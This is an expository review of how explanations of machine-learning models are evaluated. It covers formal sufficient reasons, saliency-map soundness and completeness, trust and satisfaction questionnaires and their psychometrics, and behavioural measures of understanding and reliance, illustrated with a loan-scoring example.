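Researchers in formal explainability seek that proof by looking for a sufficient reason, a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that rejects any paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its content. For the loan applicant who meets all three conditions, a high income is a sufficient reason for approval. The combination of no debts and a long job tenure is another, because the two together reach 0.5 without the income.

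A sufficient reason is perfectly sound, but it may be far from complete. If the bank mentions only the applicant's income, she won't learn that the bank would have approved her even without that income. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) report that a decision tree's output for one image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons, some very different from each other. The whole set, called the "complete reason", is too large for anyone to read. They propose summarizing it by listing the necessary features, which appear in every sufficient reason, and the relevant ones, which appear in at least one. In the loan example, all three features are relevant and none is necessary.

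The full list of input values is always a sufficient reason, so researchers try to find the smallest one. Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard this and two related tasks are for different models:

| Task | Tree-like models | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute a rule's exact precision, with all inputs equally likely | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| Check a sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | Hard |
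| Find the size of the smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Fast | Harder still |

"Hard" means that, in the worst case, the time every known method needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem. According to *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023), finding the smallest reason is still hard for decision trees even if the guarantee allows some exceptions.

Refaeli and colleagues study where neural networks become hard to explain. In a neural additive model, each feature contributes separately and the network adds the contributions, much like the loan formula. The number of checks needed to find the smallest sufficient reason for such a model grows only in proportion to the number of features, although each check can be slow. Once features interact, even in small groups of a fixed size, the worst case needs exponentially many checks. They still find efficient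 methods for networks with few overlapping interactions. For other networks, they use a stricter definition of sufficiency, which still guarantees the output but may give a longer explanation than necessary.

On a network that recognises traffic signs, the method in *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) took 7.4 seconds per image and returned 322 features on average, without guaranteeing that all of them were needed. VERIX+, the leading earlier method, took 185 seconds and returned 338. A list of 322 features may not help a person much in understanding why the network classified an image as a stop sign.

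The guarantee also holds only while no input value changes by more than 0.01. If changes that small can never alter the output, the empty set is a sufficient reason, even though the network must be using the image. Boumazouza and colleagues leave such images out of their averages. They argue that formal verification guarantees fidelity, so size is the only metric left for comparing explanations. Verification does guarantee soundness within the tested range, but the reason the method finds may still be one of billions of sufficient reasons.

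### Tests for saliency maps

In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022), Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues apply the logical terms to the explanation method as a whole. A method is complete if it can justify the label the network chose, and sound if it cannot justify labels the network rejected. Insertion tests, which restore the most important pixels first, normally check only completeness.

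A high insertion score doesn't prove that the visible pixels caused the network's original output, because the arrangement of the grey pixels can itself influence the network. In one of the researchers' examples, a network gave a photograph of a bird a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". The researchers then searched for a mask, a choice of which pixels to keep and which to grey out, that would support "frog". When they restored pixels in the order set by this mask, the network's average probability for "frog" was about 0.71.

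Their test therefore asks the method for a map for every label, computes each map's insertion score, and compares it with the network's probability for that label on the full image:

completeness = insertion score / network's probability, up to a maximum of 1

soundness = network's probability / insertion score, up to a maximum of 1

Soundness and completeness are each the lowest value across the labels. For one photograph, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. One method's maps for these labels had insertion scores of 0.70 and 0.29, so its completeness was perfect but its soundness was below 0.5. With a stronger penalty for scattered pixels, the insertion scores were 0.65 and 0.15, much closer to the network's probabilities.

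Testing every label takes a lot of computation for a network with 1,000 labels, and Gupta and colleagues ran their main comparison on a set with ten. A method can also get an undeservedly high soundness score by returning the same map for every label. Random maps scored 0.69 on soundness, compared with 0.84 for the best methods, so the soundness score means little on its own. Gupta and colleagues recommend the test as a sanity check and warn against treating it as proof that a method is safe to deploy.

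This soundness also differs from that of Kulesza and colleagues, for whom false information makes an explanation less sound. A map that ranks irrelevant pixels highly contains false information, but this lowers its *completeness* score, because the insertion test then adds the useful pixels later.

Li and colleagues stay closer to the original meaning, and they need only one map per image. To estimate soundness, they add the highest-ranked features in batches until the model reaches a chosen accuracy. Batches that barely improve accuracy count as false attributions. To compare completeness, they remove every feature whose attribution exceeds a threshold and see how far accuracy falls. This comparison can rank two methods, but it doesn't measure how much of the model either explanation covers.

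Both procedures assume that higher accuracy means the model has received more of the information it uses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the soundness estimate can be wrong when features work in combination. If a loan model uses income only together with job tenure, adding income first would change nothing, so the procedure could label income as false even though it is essential. Adding features in batches reduces this problem.

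### A music recommender with four kinds of explanation

Kulesza and colleagues wanted to know whether soundness or completeness helps people more. They built a music recommender from the listening habits of about 200,000 users of the website Last.fm. Each participant named five artists. The system found 15 listeners with similar taste and used them to pick 20 more artists. It then chose up to eight songs by combining the predictions of 100 bagged decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data.

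The 17 participants were 19 to 34 years old, and none had a background in computer science. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups and gave them explanations on paper. To lower soundness, they replaced the 100 trees in the explanation with one tree that approximated them or with a stump (a tree that checks a single feature). To lower completeness, they left out information.

| Soundness / completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | System's confidence | Overview of the process |
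|---|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | Sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium / medium | One tree | 10 | Yes | No |
| High / low | Sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low / high | One-feature stump | 15 | Yes | Yes |

After each song, a researcher asked why the system had recommended it. The mental-model score, a behavioural measure, was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. Participants whose explanations were high in both soundness and completeness had three of the four best scores, and only they correctly described how the system chose songs. The group with low soundness and high completeness had the second-highest average. Most of the medium group and the group with high soundness but low completeness did poorly. The researchers had expected the medium explanations to do best.

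The other two results came from self-reports. Participants rated whether learning about the system was worth the time, and how much mental demand, effort and frustration it involved. Both high-completeness groups reported a better balance between the benefit and these demands than the other groups did. The group with low soundness and high completeness reported a balance more than three times as favourable as that of the medium group or the group with high soundness and low completeness.

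Trust in the explanations followed a different pattern. The three lowest trust scores came from the group with low soundness and high completeness, while most participants whose explanations were high in both gave high scores. Each score was the sum of two ratings, one for how accurate the explanations seemed and one for whether they included everything important.

### Does completeness matter more than soundness?

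Kulesza and colleagues concluded that it does, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social-science research on explanation, repeats the claim. The study is too small to support their conclusion as a general rule. Each group had four or five people, so one unusually attentive participant could change a group's average considerably. The researchers called the study qualitative.

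The study tested only four of the nine possible combinations of low, medium and high, which makes the two properties even harder to compare. Two pairs of groups differ in only one property, and in both pairs the explanations high in soundness and completeness produced better mental models. This suggests that each property helps when the other is already high. The results can't show which property matters more, because there is no common unit for comparing the change from a stump to 100 trees with the addition of the overview and ten more listeners. The overview also described how the system picked artists, and knowing this counted towards the mental-model score.

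The low-soundness explanation was arguably incomplete as well, since the stump showed one feature of each song while the real trees used several. One participant complained that the sheet repeatedly listed loudness and never mentioned energy or anything else. Kulesza and colleagues say that this group wrongly rated its explanations as incomplete, but the rating was reasonable for the part that explained how songs were chosen.

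This overlap may help explain why participants barely distinguished the two properties. Their ratings of accuracy and coverage differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. Participants given explanations with high completeness and low soundness rated them as slightly more sound than complete. People can't easily tell what an explanation has left out, so such ratings are poor evidence about either property.

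Later experiments have been larger, but they don't vary soundness and completeness independently. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, had 124 participants watch an AI play a simple strategy game. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing the AI's expected rewards, and others saw both or neither. Only the group with both had significantly better mental-model scores than the group with neither. This fits the idea that more complete explanations help, but the group with both also reported a disproportionately high mental load, and in some situations it predicted the AI's next move worse than every other group.

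*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) found a disadvantage of completeness in 104 survey responses about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Full explanations listed all the system's relevant goals, beliefs and preferences, while contrastive ones gave only the factors that explained why it had done one thing instead of another. For the robot, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.0 with full explanations and 3.5 with contrastive ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.17 and 3.67. In two of the six scenarios, participants given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those given no explanation.

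Winikoff measured trust and perceived understanding, so the shorter explanations may not have taught people more. These explanations may also have been complete enough for the question, because someone who asks why the robot used its own staff card instead of a colleague's doesn't need to know why it was getting coffee.

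## How are trust, satisfaction and confidence measured?

Winikoff's median trust score of 3.5 for the robot means little unless the reader knows what participants were asked. Researchers often use the same word for different attitudes, and many of their questionnaires have had little testing.

### Trust, satisfaction, understanding and confidence

In 1995, Roger Mayer and colleagues defined trust between people as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. John Lee and Katrina See adapted the idea to machines in 2004, defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. According to *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), this is the most common definition in research on trust in AI. Both definitions assume that the person has something to lose,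 but a paid participant rating a fictional loan model usually doesn't.

Trust is also distinct from reliance, which is a behaviour. A loan officer can follow a model that she distrusts because her manager insists.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system being explained. This is nearly the same as perceived understanding, a person's own rating of how well she understands the model. In this report, confidence means how sure a participant is that her own answer is right, but some questionnaires use the word to mean trust. For example, *EXMOS* (2024) has a trust question that begins "What is your confidence in the AI system?"

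In the loan example, statements for participants to rate could look like this:

| Attitude | Statement |
|---|---|
| Trust in the model | The model's scores are a good basis for lending decisions. |
| Trust in the explanation | This table shows the real reasons for the score. |
| Satisfaction | The explanation has enough detail for me. |
| Perceived understanding | I understand how the model calculates a score. |
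| Confidence | I am sure that I predicted the next score correctly. |

Trust in an explanation and trust in the model can move in opposite directions, which an average of the two ratings would hide. For example, if an explanation shows that the model deducts points for the applicant's postcode, a loan officer may believe the explanation and therefore stop trusting the model.

Published studies use the word "trust" for attitudes toward both the AI and its explanations. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) took a trust scale from automation research and reworded its statements to be about the explanation. The questions collected in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) include whether people trust the AI's assistance and whether the explanation adds to their trust in its predictions. To answer the second question, participants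 have to work out what caused their own attitude. A better way to measure the explanation's effect is to compare the trust ratings of people who saw it with those of people who didn't.

### The most common questionnaires

Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight statements, which participants rate from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). One is "This explanation of how the [tool] works has sufficient detail". Others are about whether the explanation seems complete, is useful to participants' goals, and lets them judge when to trust the tool. Researchers often add up the ratings. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), the average total was 27.8 for counterfactual explanations and 22.8 for causal ones, or about 3.5 and 2.8 per statement.

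The same team's trust scale also has eight statements, all about the system. They include "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable" and, with reversed scoring, "I am wary of the [tool]". Hoffman and colleagues meant it for people with considerable experience of the system, and they recommend repeating it during a study because trust changes. One statement is about the tool's speed, which seems to have little to do with trust.

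In 2000, Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published the most widely used trust scale, which measures trust in automation in general. Participants rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable". Hoffman and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to ask whether a machine has integrity, and they think the first four statements all mean much the same thing.

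Many studies ask a single question instead, such as "Do you trust the AI?" Answering takes a few seconds, so researchers can repeat the question after every instance. Scharowski and colleagues advise against single questions for anything as complex as trust, although they used one to check that participants found some of their videos riskier than others. A single question is probably enough to measure confidence in a particular answer.

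### What Cronbach's alpha shows

If several statements measure the same attitude, a participant who agrees with one should tend to agree with the others. The usual measure of this internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score)

where k is the number of statements. Alpha is close to 1 if the ratings rise and fall together, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

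Alpha also rises with the number of statements. If all the statements have the same variance and each pair correlates at 0.3, three statements give an alpha of 0.56, eight give 0.77 and twenty give 0.90. A long questionnaire can therefore look consistent even if its statements are only loosely related.

A high alpha shows that the statements have something in common, but not what it is. If a researcher wrote eight statements about how tidy the loan table looks and called the total "trust", alpha would be high, and the swapped table would get the same score as the correct one.

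In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants rated explanations of why a system had flagged product reviews as fake. Cronbach's alpha was 0.86 for satisfaction, 0.83 for trust and 0.88 for understandability, so each scale was internally consistent. But after correction for measurement error, the three scales correlated with each other at 0.95 to 0.99. Participants may have formed one overall impression of each explanation and reported it three times. Alternatively, feeling that they understood may have produced satisfaction and trust. These ratings can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

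A common test for such overlap is the Fornell–Larcker criterion. It takes the share of the variation in a scale's ratings that the intended attitude explains, and the square root of that share should be larger than the scale's correlation with any other scale. Satisfaction failed this test because its square root was 0.87 and its correlation with understandability was 0.99. Cognitive load, meaning how much mental effort the explanation seemed to take, passed with a square root of 0.89 and a highest correlation of 0.35.

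Separate ratings are possible. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), all five scales passed this test, including the clarity of the explanation, satisfaction with the chosen product or hotel, and difficulty of choosing. These scales measured more clearly different things.

### One trust scale or two?

Researchers use factor analysis to test how many underlying attitudes are needed to explain the pattern of answers. Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust, so a single attitude should be enough. Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people in the United States, who each watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other. The failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot said the sky was brown.

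A model in which every statement measures a single attitude fitted the answers badly. Its RMSEA, a standard index of error, was 0.157, and researchers want less than 0.06. Splitting the scale into trust and distrust and dropping two statements reduced this to 0.110, which is still too high, although two other indices were acceptable. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust separately. For example, a user might trust a chatbot to write poems but distrust its scientific references.

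The split could also come from the wording. All the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive, and people sometimes misread negative statements or answer them differently. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that trust and distrust also differ in how strongly they correlate with positive and negative emotions. That difference doesn't rule out an effect of wording.

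The trust scale of Hoffman and colleagues did better in the same experiment. A model with a single underlying attitude fitted the responses reasonably well, with an error of 0.073, and alpha was 0.95. This is good evidence that the scale's statements measure the same attitude. But nobody in the experiment saw an explanation, and the working and failing systems were extremely different, so the results don't show whether the scale can detect the smaller changes in trust that an explanation might cause.

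### Has anyone validated the Explanation Satisfaction Scale?

A scale is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that their satisfaction scale is valid, but they give little evidence for this.

The team first asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They converted the votes into an agreement score between −1 and 1, counting "useful" the same as "essential". The guideline they cite requires an average of at least 0.50. The average was 0.60 among the computer scientists but only 0.43 among people with doctorates. The team dropped one statement about irrelevant details, which many people found confusing.

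This kind of agreement between raters shows that experts consider the questions relevant. Participants may still disagree about an explanation, and that doesn't necessarily mean the scale is flawed, because one loan applicant may want the whole formula and another only the main reason.

The reported alpha was 0.86 and the average correlation between statements was 0.71, but these figures are inconsistent. If the eight statements had equal variances, an average correlation of 0.71 would give an alpha of about 0.95, and an alpha of 0.86 would require an average correlation of about 0.43. Either alpha would be acceptable, but at least one of the reported figures is probably wrong.

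Eight students and junior researchers at Hoffman's institute rated good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But the published scale has eight items, each rated up to 5, so the highest possible score is 40. The volunteers must have used a different version, or the team must have scored it differently.

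The 2018 paper contains no factor analysis and no test of whether satisfaction is distinct from trust or perceived understanding. The scale overlaps somewhat with both, because it includes a statement about each. The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), also refers to the team's own psychometric evaluations. No one seems to have independently tested the satisfaction scale as Scharowski and colleagues tested the trust scale. The satisfaction scale is best described as partly validated, because there is some evidence for its consistency and relevance but very little that it measures satisfaction in particular.

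Later studies also change the wording. In the original scale, respondents rate whether the explanation is useful to "my goals", while the version in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) refers to "the intended goals", which may not be the respondent's own. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* reports an alpha of 0.746 for the satisfaction scale, which is acceptable but clearly lower than the original figure. Scharowski and colleagues note that researchers should retest a scale after any change but rarely do.

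### Which qualities predict satisfaction?

A satisfaction score doesn't show what people liked. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, looked for an answer in ratings of 30 counterfactual explanations. One told a 31-year-old woman that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn above the average. After exclusions, 196 people had rated every explanation for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. A regression then estimated how much satisfaction rises with each extra point for one quality if the other six stay the same:

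| Quality | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Trust | +0.36 |
| Feasibility | +0.36 |
| Completeness | +0.17 |
| Complexity | +0.08 |
| Consistency | +0.07 |
| Fairness | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Understandability | −0.07 |

Together, the seven ratings accounted for about three quarters of the variation in satisfaction. Without trust and feasibility, the other five still accounted for 58%, and completeness became the strongest predictor.

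"Trust" here means the belief that the suggested change would produce the promised outcome, which differs from trust in the model and slightly from trust in the explanation. Feasibility means that the person could realistically make the change. Both are good reasons to like advice, but a loan applicant might find a bank's advice to stay in her job for another year believable and feasible even if the model ignored job tenure.

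Two of the smaller numbers are easy to misread. The "understandability" question measured whether participants understood the phrasing, mainly to identify people with poor English, so its negative number doesn't mean that understanding a model makes people less satisfied. Participants rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), and satisfaction was highest near the middle, a pattern that a straight-line regression largely misses. Domnich and colleagues' charts show that people disliked both extremes, although the researchers suggest that complexity is fairly independent of satisfaction.

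Overall impressions may also explain much of the strong prediction. Five of the seven ratings, including trust, feasibility and fairness, mostly reflected a single factor. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), an earlier paper on the same data, suggests that people grade an explanation as a whole. Some participants also gave high or low ratings to nearly everything, which makes any two ratings correlate. The results also held for explanations not used to fit the regression, but the same people had rated those too. To find out whether feasibility causes satisfaction, researchers would have to vary feasibility and keep everything else the same.

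### What distorts the ratings?

People with different backgrounds may use a scale differently. Domnich and colleagues grouped participants by their rating patterns and found that the groups differed in machine-learning experience (p = 0.03) and medical background (p = 0.02). They suggest that experts are more critical. However, they tested six characteristics, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests. The effect is not established, but the possibility is a reason to record participants' backgrounds.

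Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to hear and rate the explanations accordingly, particularly if they know that she built the system. Collecting ratings anonymously and showing each group only one kind of explanation can reduce this bias. It is hard to eliminate, because participants can infer from a polished explanation which version the researcher prefers.

A more serious problem for this field is the illusion of understanding, in which people overestimate how well they understand complicated systems. They often notice the gaps only when they have to explain how the system works, and Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking them to do so. Yet Hoffman and colleagues also define satisfaction as a feeling of understanding, so the illusion directly raises scores on their satisfaction scale. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*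 that perceived understanding often exceeds what people can demonstrate.

Ratings may not even reflect whether an explanation contains any information. Shymanski and colleagues gave one group of participants no explanations, another "placebic" explanations without useful content, and a third explanations they could act on. The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the AI agent or in their ratings of how well it explained itself. However, each group had only about 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

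Ratings are still useful for questions about opinions. Only a rejected applicant can say whether she finds the bank's reasons acceptable, or which of two equally accurate explanations she would rather receive. Ratings can also measure perceived effort. Two loan officers may predict the model's scores equally well, even if one finds the explanations easy and the other finds them exhausting. Response times are a poor substitute for these ratings because a slow answer can come from difficulty, care or distraction. In the study of fake reviews, cognitive load was the only rating that clearly measured something different from the rest.

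## How can understanding and reliance be measured from behaviour?

A loan officer who says she understands the model may be mistaken. Researchers can check by giving her a task with a correct answer, such as predicting the model's next score. The common tasks differ in what participants see and what the researcher hides from them:

| Task | Participants see | Researcher withholds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
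| Forward simulation | Explained examples, then a new input | The model's output for the new input | Share of outputs predicted correctly |
| Counterfactual simulation | An input with its output and explanation, and a changed version of the input | The output for the changed version | Share of outputs predicted correctly |
| Estimating accuracy | A sample of outputs with explanations | The correct answers | Gap between the estimated and true accuracy |
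| Spotting errors | An input and an explanation | Whether the model is right | Share of right and wrong outputs identified |
| Making a decision | A case, the AI's advice and an explanation | The correct answer | Accuracy of the decisions, and which advice people follow |

The simulation tasks test whether people understand the model, and the other three test whether they know when to rely on it. In a counterfactual simulation for the loan example, participants could see the attribution for the applicant who scored 1.0 and predict what she would have scored if she had just changed jobs. The correct answer is 0.8.

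### When the explanation gives away the answer

Doshi-Velez and Kim originally described forward simulation as predicting an output from an input and the explanation of that same output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that this task can be trivial. Participants can find the applicant's score of 1.0 by adding her contributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they would get the same answer from the swapped table. Because of this problem, called leakage, participants can predict every output correctly without learning how the model works.

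The usual remedy is to show people explanations for some inputs and test them on different ones. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same inputs for both.

Leakage doesn't matter if the researcher only wants to know how easy an explanation is to use. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote rules by hand about the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens. Participants could see the rules while they worked out a recommendation, checked one, or said whether a change in the alien's situation would change it. Because the rules didn't come from a model, a correct answer showed only that the participant had applied them properly, but that was enough to compare formats. Adding newly defined concepts to the rules affected performance more than repeating terms did.

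### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The methods explained two models, one that classified movie reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

They separated the explained examples from the test questions and added three other controls. They measured each participant's accuracy before and after adding explanations to the same examples. They chose test inputs on which the model was wrong half the time, so someone who always gave the true answer would score only 50%. They also required a prediction for every input, so a method couldn't do well by covering only a few easy cases.

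In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for a changed input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The left and right pairs of result columns divide the same responses in different ways.

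| Method | Forward | Counterfactual | Reviews | Personal records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (a weighted sum that imitates the model near one input) | +5.7 | +5.3 | +1.0 | **+11.3** |
| Anchor (an if-then rule) | +0.9 | +5.7 | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype (a similar, typical example) | −2.6 | **+9.5** | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary (edits that change the output) | −0.9 | +2.5 | −1.9 | +5.3 |
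| All four combined | −2.1 | +7.4 | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The experiment could also have missed real benefits, because the 95% confidence intervals extended about 8 to 13 points in each direction.

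No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice could account for part of any improvement, though Hase and Bansal attribute it to the explanations alone. Practice probably didn't help much in the forward test, where accuracy hardly changed for most methods. Participants couldn't look at the examples while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering them, so a poor forward score may partly reflect poor memory.

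One counterfactual question shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition. The changed review began "A teary film" and had a different ending. Anchor's rule no longer applied, so it gave participants no information about the new output, which was negative. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this question were correct after participants saw the explanations.

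Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. These ratings did not predict whether they would answer the counterfactual question correctly.

### Predicting what an agent will do

Some models make a long series of decisions instead of one. Reinforcement learning trains a software agent to collect as much reward as possible over time, so participants can predict its next move or what it is ultimately trying to achieve. Gyevnar and Towers compare several such measures, using a small game in which a soldier protects a villager from skeletons:

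| Measure | What participants do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict the agent's next move or moves | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about a plan with thousands of moves |
| Goal | Choose the agent's overall goal from a list | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | Predict what the agent will try to do over the next few moves | There is no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
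| Counterfactual policy | Find a change in the situation that would change the agent's action | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Task completion | Work with the agent towards a shared score | A team can do well without explanations |
| Conflict within the team | Work with the agent while researchers count misunderstandings, duplicated work and blocked moves | Difficult to measure |

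They suggest recording response times as well, but warn that these are very noisy.

Each measure can test only explanations that don't leak the answers to its questions. A next-action test can't include explanations that name the next action, and a goal test can't include any that state the goal. A counterfactual explanation often contains the answer to a counterfactual policy question. Gyevnar and Towers recommend adding a condition without explanations to find out how well people can guess.

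In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested the goal measure with 100 people. They trained four agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw explanations of an agent's decisions and chose its goal from the four. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation, and guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

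| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent playing on from a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The averages include some correct answers that participants could reach by shortcuts. With the reward forecasts, participants were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that tried to lose a life, but only about 30% of the time about the others. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. With the next-action sentences, participants did best on survival, at 46.5%. But they chose survival in 144 of 400 answers, when it was correct for only 100, so some of that success probably came from a tendency to guess survival.

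The videos clearly helped people recognise what the agent was doing, but they may not have explained much about why, since viewers can guess Ms. Pac-Man's goal from seeing her chase ghosts. Towers had helped develop the two methods that came top, which is a good reason for another team to repeat the study.

Participants were often overconfident. Those who felt very confident after reading a next-action sentence were right only 20.8% of the time. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the survey confusing and that it had no attention checks after the introductory questions.

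### How wrong is a wrong prediction?

Scoring each prediction as right or wrong works badly when there are many possible answers. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, asked 86 people to predict four moves by an AI playing an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe with 36 squares. On the four moves, 10, 3, 3 and 80 people chose the correct square. If nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds, the scores can't show which explanations helped more. This scoring also gives no credit for close predictions. On the second move, 62% of participants chose the same wrong square, which was one of the agent's four top-ranked squares.

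They therefore propose a measure called Loss in Value, which gives partial credit:

loss in value = agent's value for the move it made − agent's value for the predicted move

In this game, a move's value is the agent's estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. On the first move, the best square had a value of 0.2118 and the second-best 0.2009, so predicting the second-best gave a loss of 0.0109. On the second move, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011, so the same mistake gave a loss of 0.0427, about four times as large. Predicting a different move with the same value gives a loss of zero.

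The benefits of partial credit have been modest so far. Right-or-wrong scoring showed no significant differences between the study's eight groups, who had seen different combinations of explanations. Partial credit, using a related measure that compares the ranks of the moves instead of their values, showed one significant difference (p = 0.04). A reanalysis of the strategy-game experiment by Anderson and colleagues found no significant differences.

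Hamid, Dodge and colleagues had more success in *Loss in Value*, where 69 people each saw one of two versions of an agent's explanations. Loss in Value scoring showed differences between the versions on 6 of 17 predictions, compared with one for right-or-wrong scoring. The researchers identified these differences from charts, not significance tests, but the differences led them to a problem with one version, which listed the agent's top five options from its previous turn. The list was a good guide while the game continued in the same direction, but it misled people when the latest move had changed the situation.

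Loss in Value needs a model that assigns a value or probability to each option. It also relies on the agent's own estimates, so a prediction can have a small loss even if the predicted move would actually be disastrous.

### Spotting the model's errors

People who can't predict a model's exact output may still know how often it is right. If a loan officer estimates that the model is right 90% of the time and the true figure is 80%, her estimate is off by 10 percentage points. Even if her estimate were correct, she might not know which decisions are wrong.

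Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested the ability to spot individual errors. They showed 139 people photographs with the correct label and an explanation, but hid the model's output. Participants had to judge whether the output was correct, as it was for half of the photographs. These are the results for three of the six explanation methods:

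| Explanation | Accuracy | Correct outputs recognised | Wrong outputs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 70% | 75% | 64% |
| GradCAM (saliency map) | 60% | 78% | 42% |
| SHAP (saliency map) | 56% | 34% | 78% |

Labarta and colleagues conclude that SHAP was by far the best at helping people question the AI, but people who saw SHAP maps also rejected about two thirds of the correct outputs. Someone who rejected everything would recognise 100% of the wrong outputs, so the share of wrong outputs recognised means little without the share of correct outputs rejected. SHAP seems mainly to have made people suspicious, while GradCAM made them too accepting.

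Confidence scores helped with both kinds of output. They showed the model's level of certainty for its top three answers, which is useful for finding errors but does not explain the output.

The researchers acknowledge that the task is artificial, because real users normally know the AI's output but not the correct answer. The task can also penalise a sensible judgement. In an example the researchers give, a classifier recognised a horse from a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. A participant who saw the tag highlighted might reasonably decide that the model had answered wrongly, and would lose a point because the model's answer was correct.

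### Over-reliance and under-reliance

In a decision task, over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Suppose a loan officer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI's help:

| | She follows the advice | She rejects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| AI is wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |

agreement = (76 + 14) / 100 = 90%

over-reliance = 14 / 20 = 70%

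under-reliance = 4 / 80 = 5%

joint accuracy = (76 + 6) / 100 = 82%

Her 6 rejections of wrong advice count towards joint accuracy because there are only two possible answers. She does slightly better than the AI would alone but still accepts most of its errors.

The agreement of 90% might look like evidence of well-placed trust. But two other officers could have the same agreement and very different results:

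| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 80 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| Original officer | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 5% | 82% |
| Officer B | 70 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 12.5% | 70% |

Officer B would do better by accepting every AI recommendation. Measuring agreement can't distinguish her from Officer A, because it does not account for whether the advice was correct.

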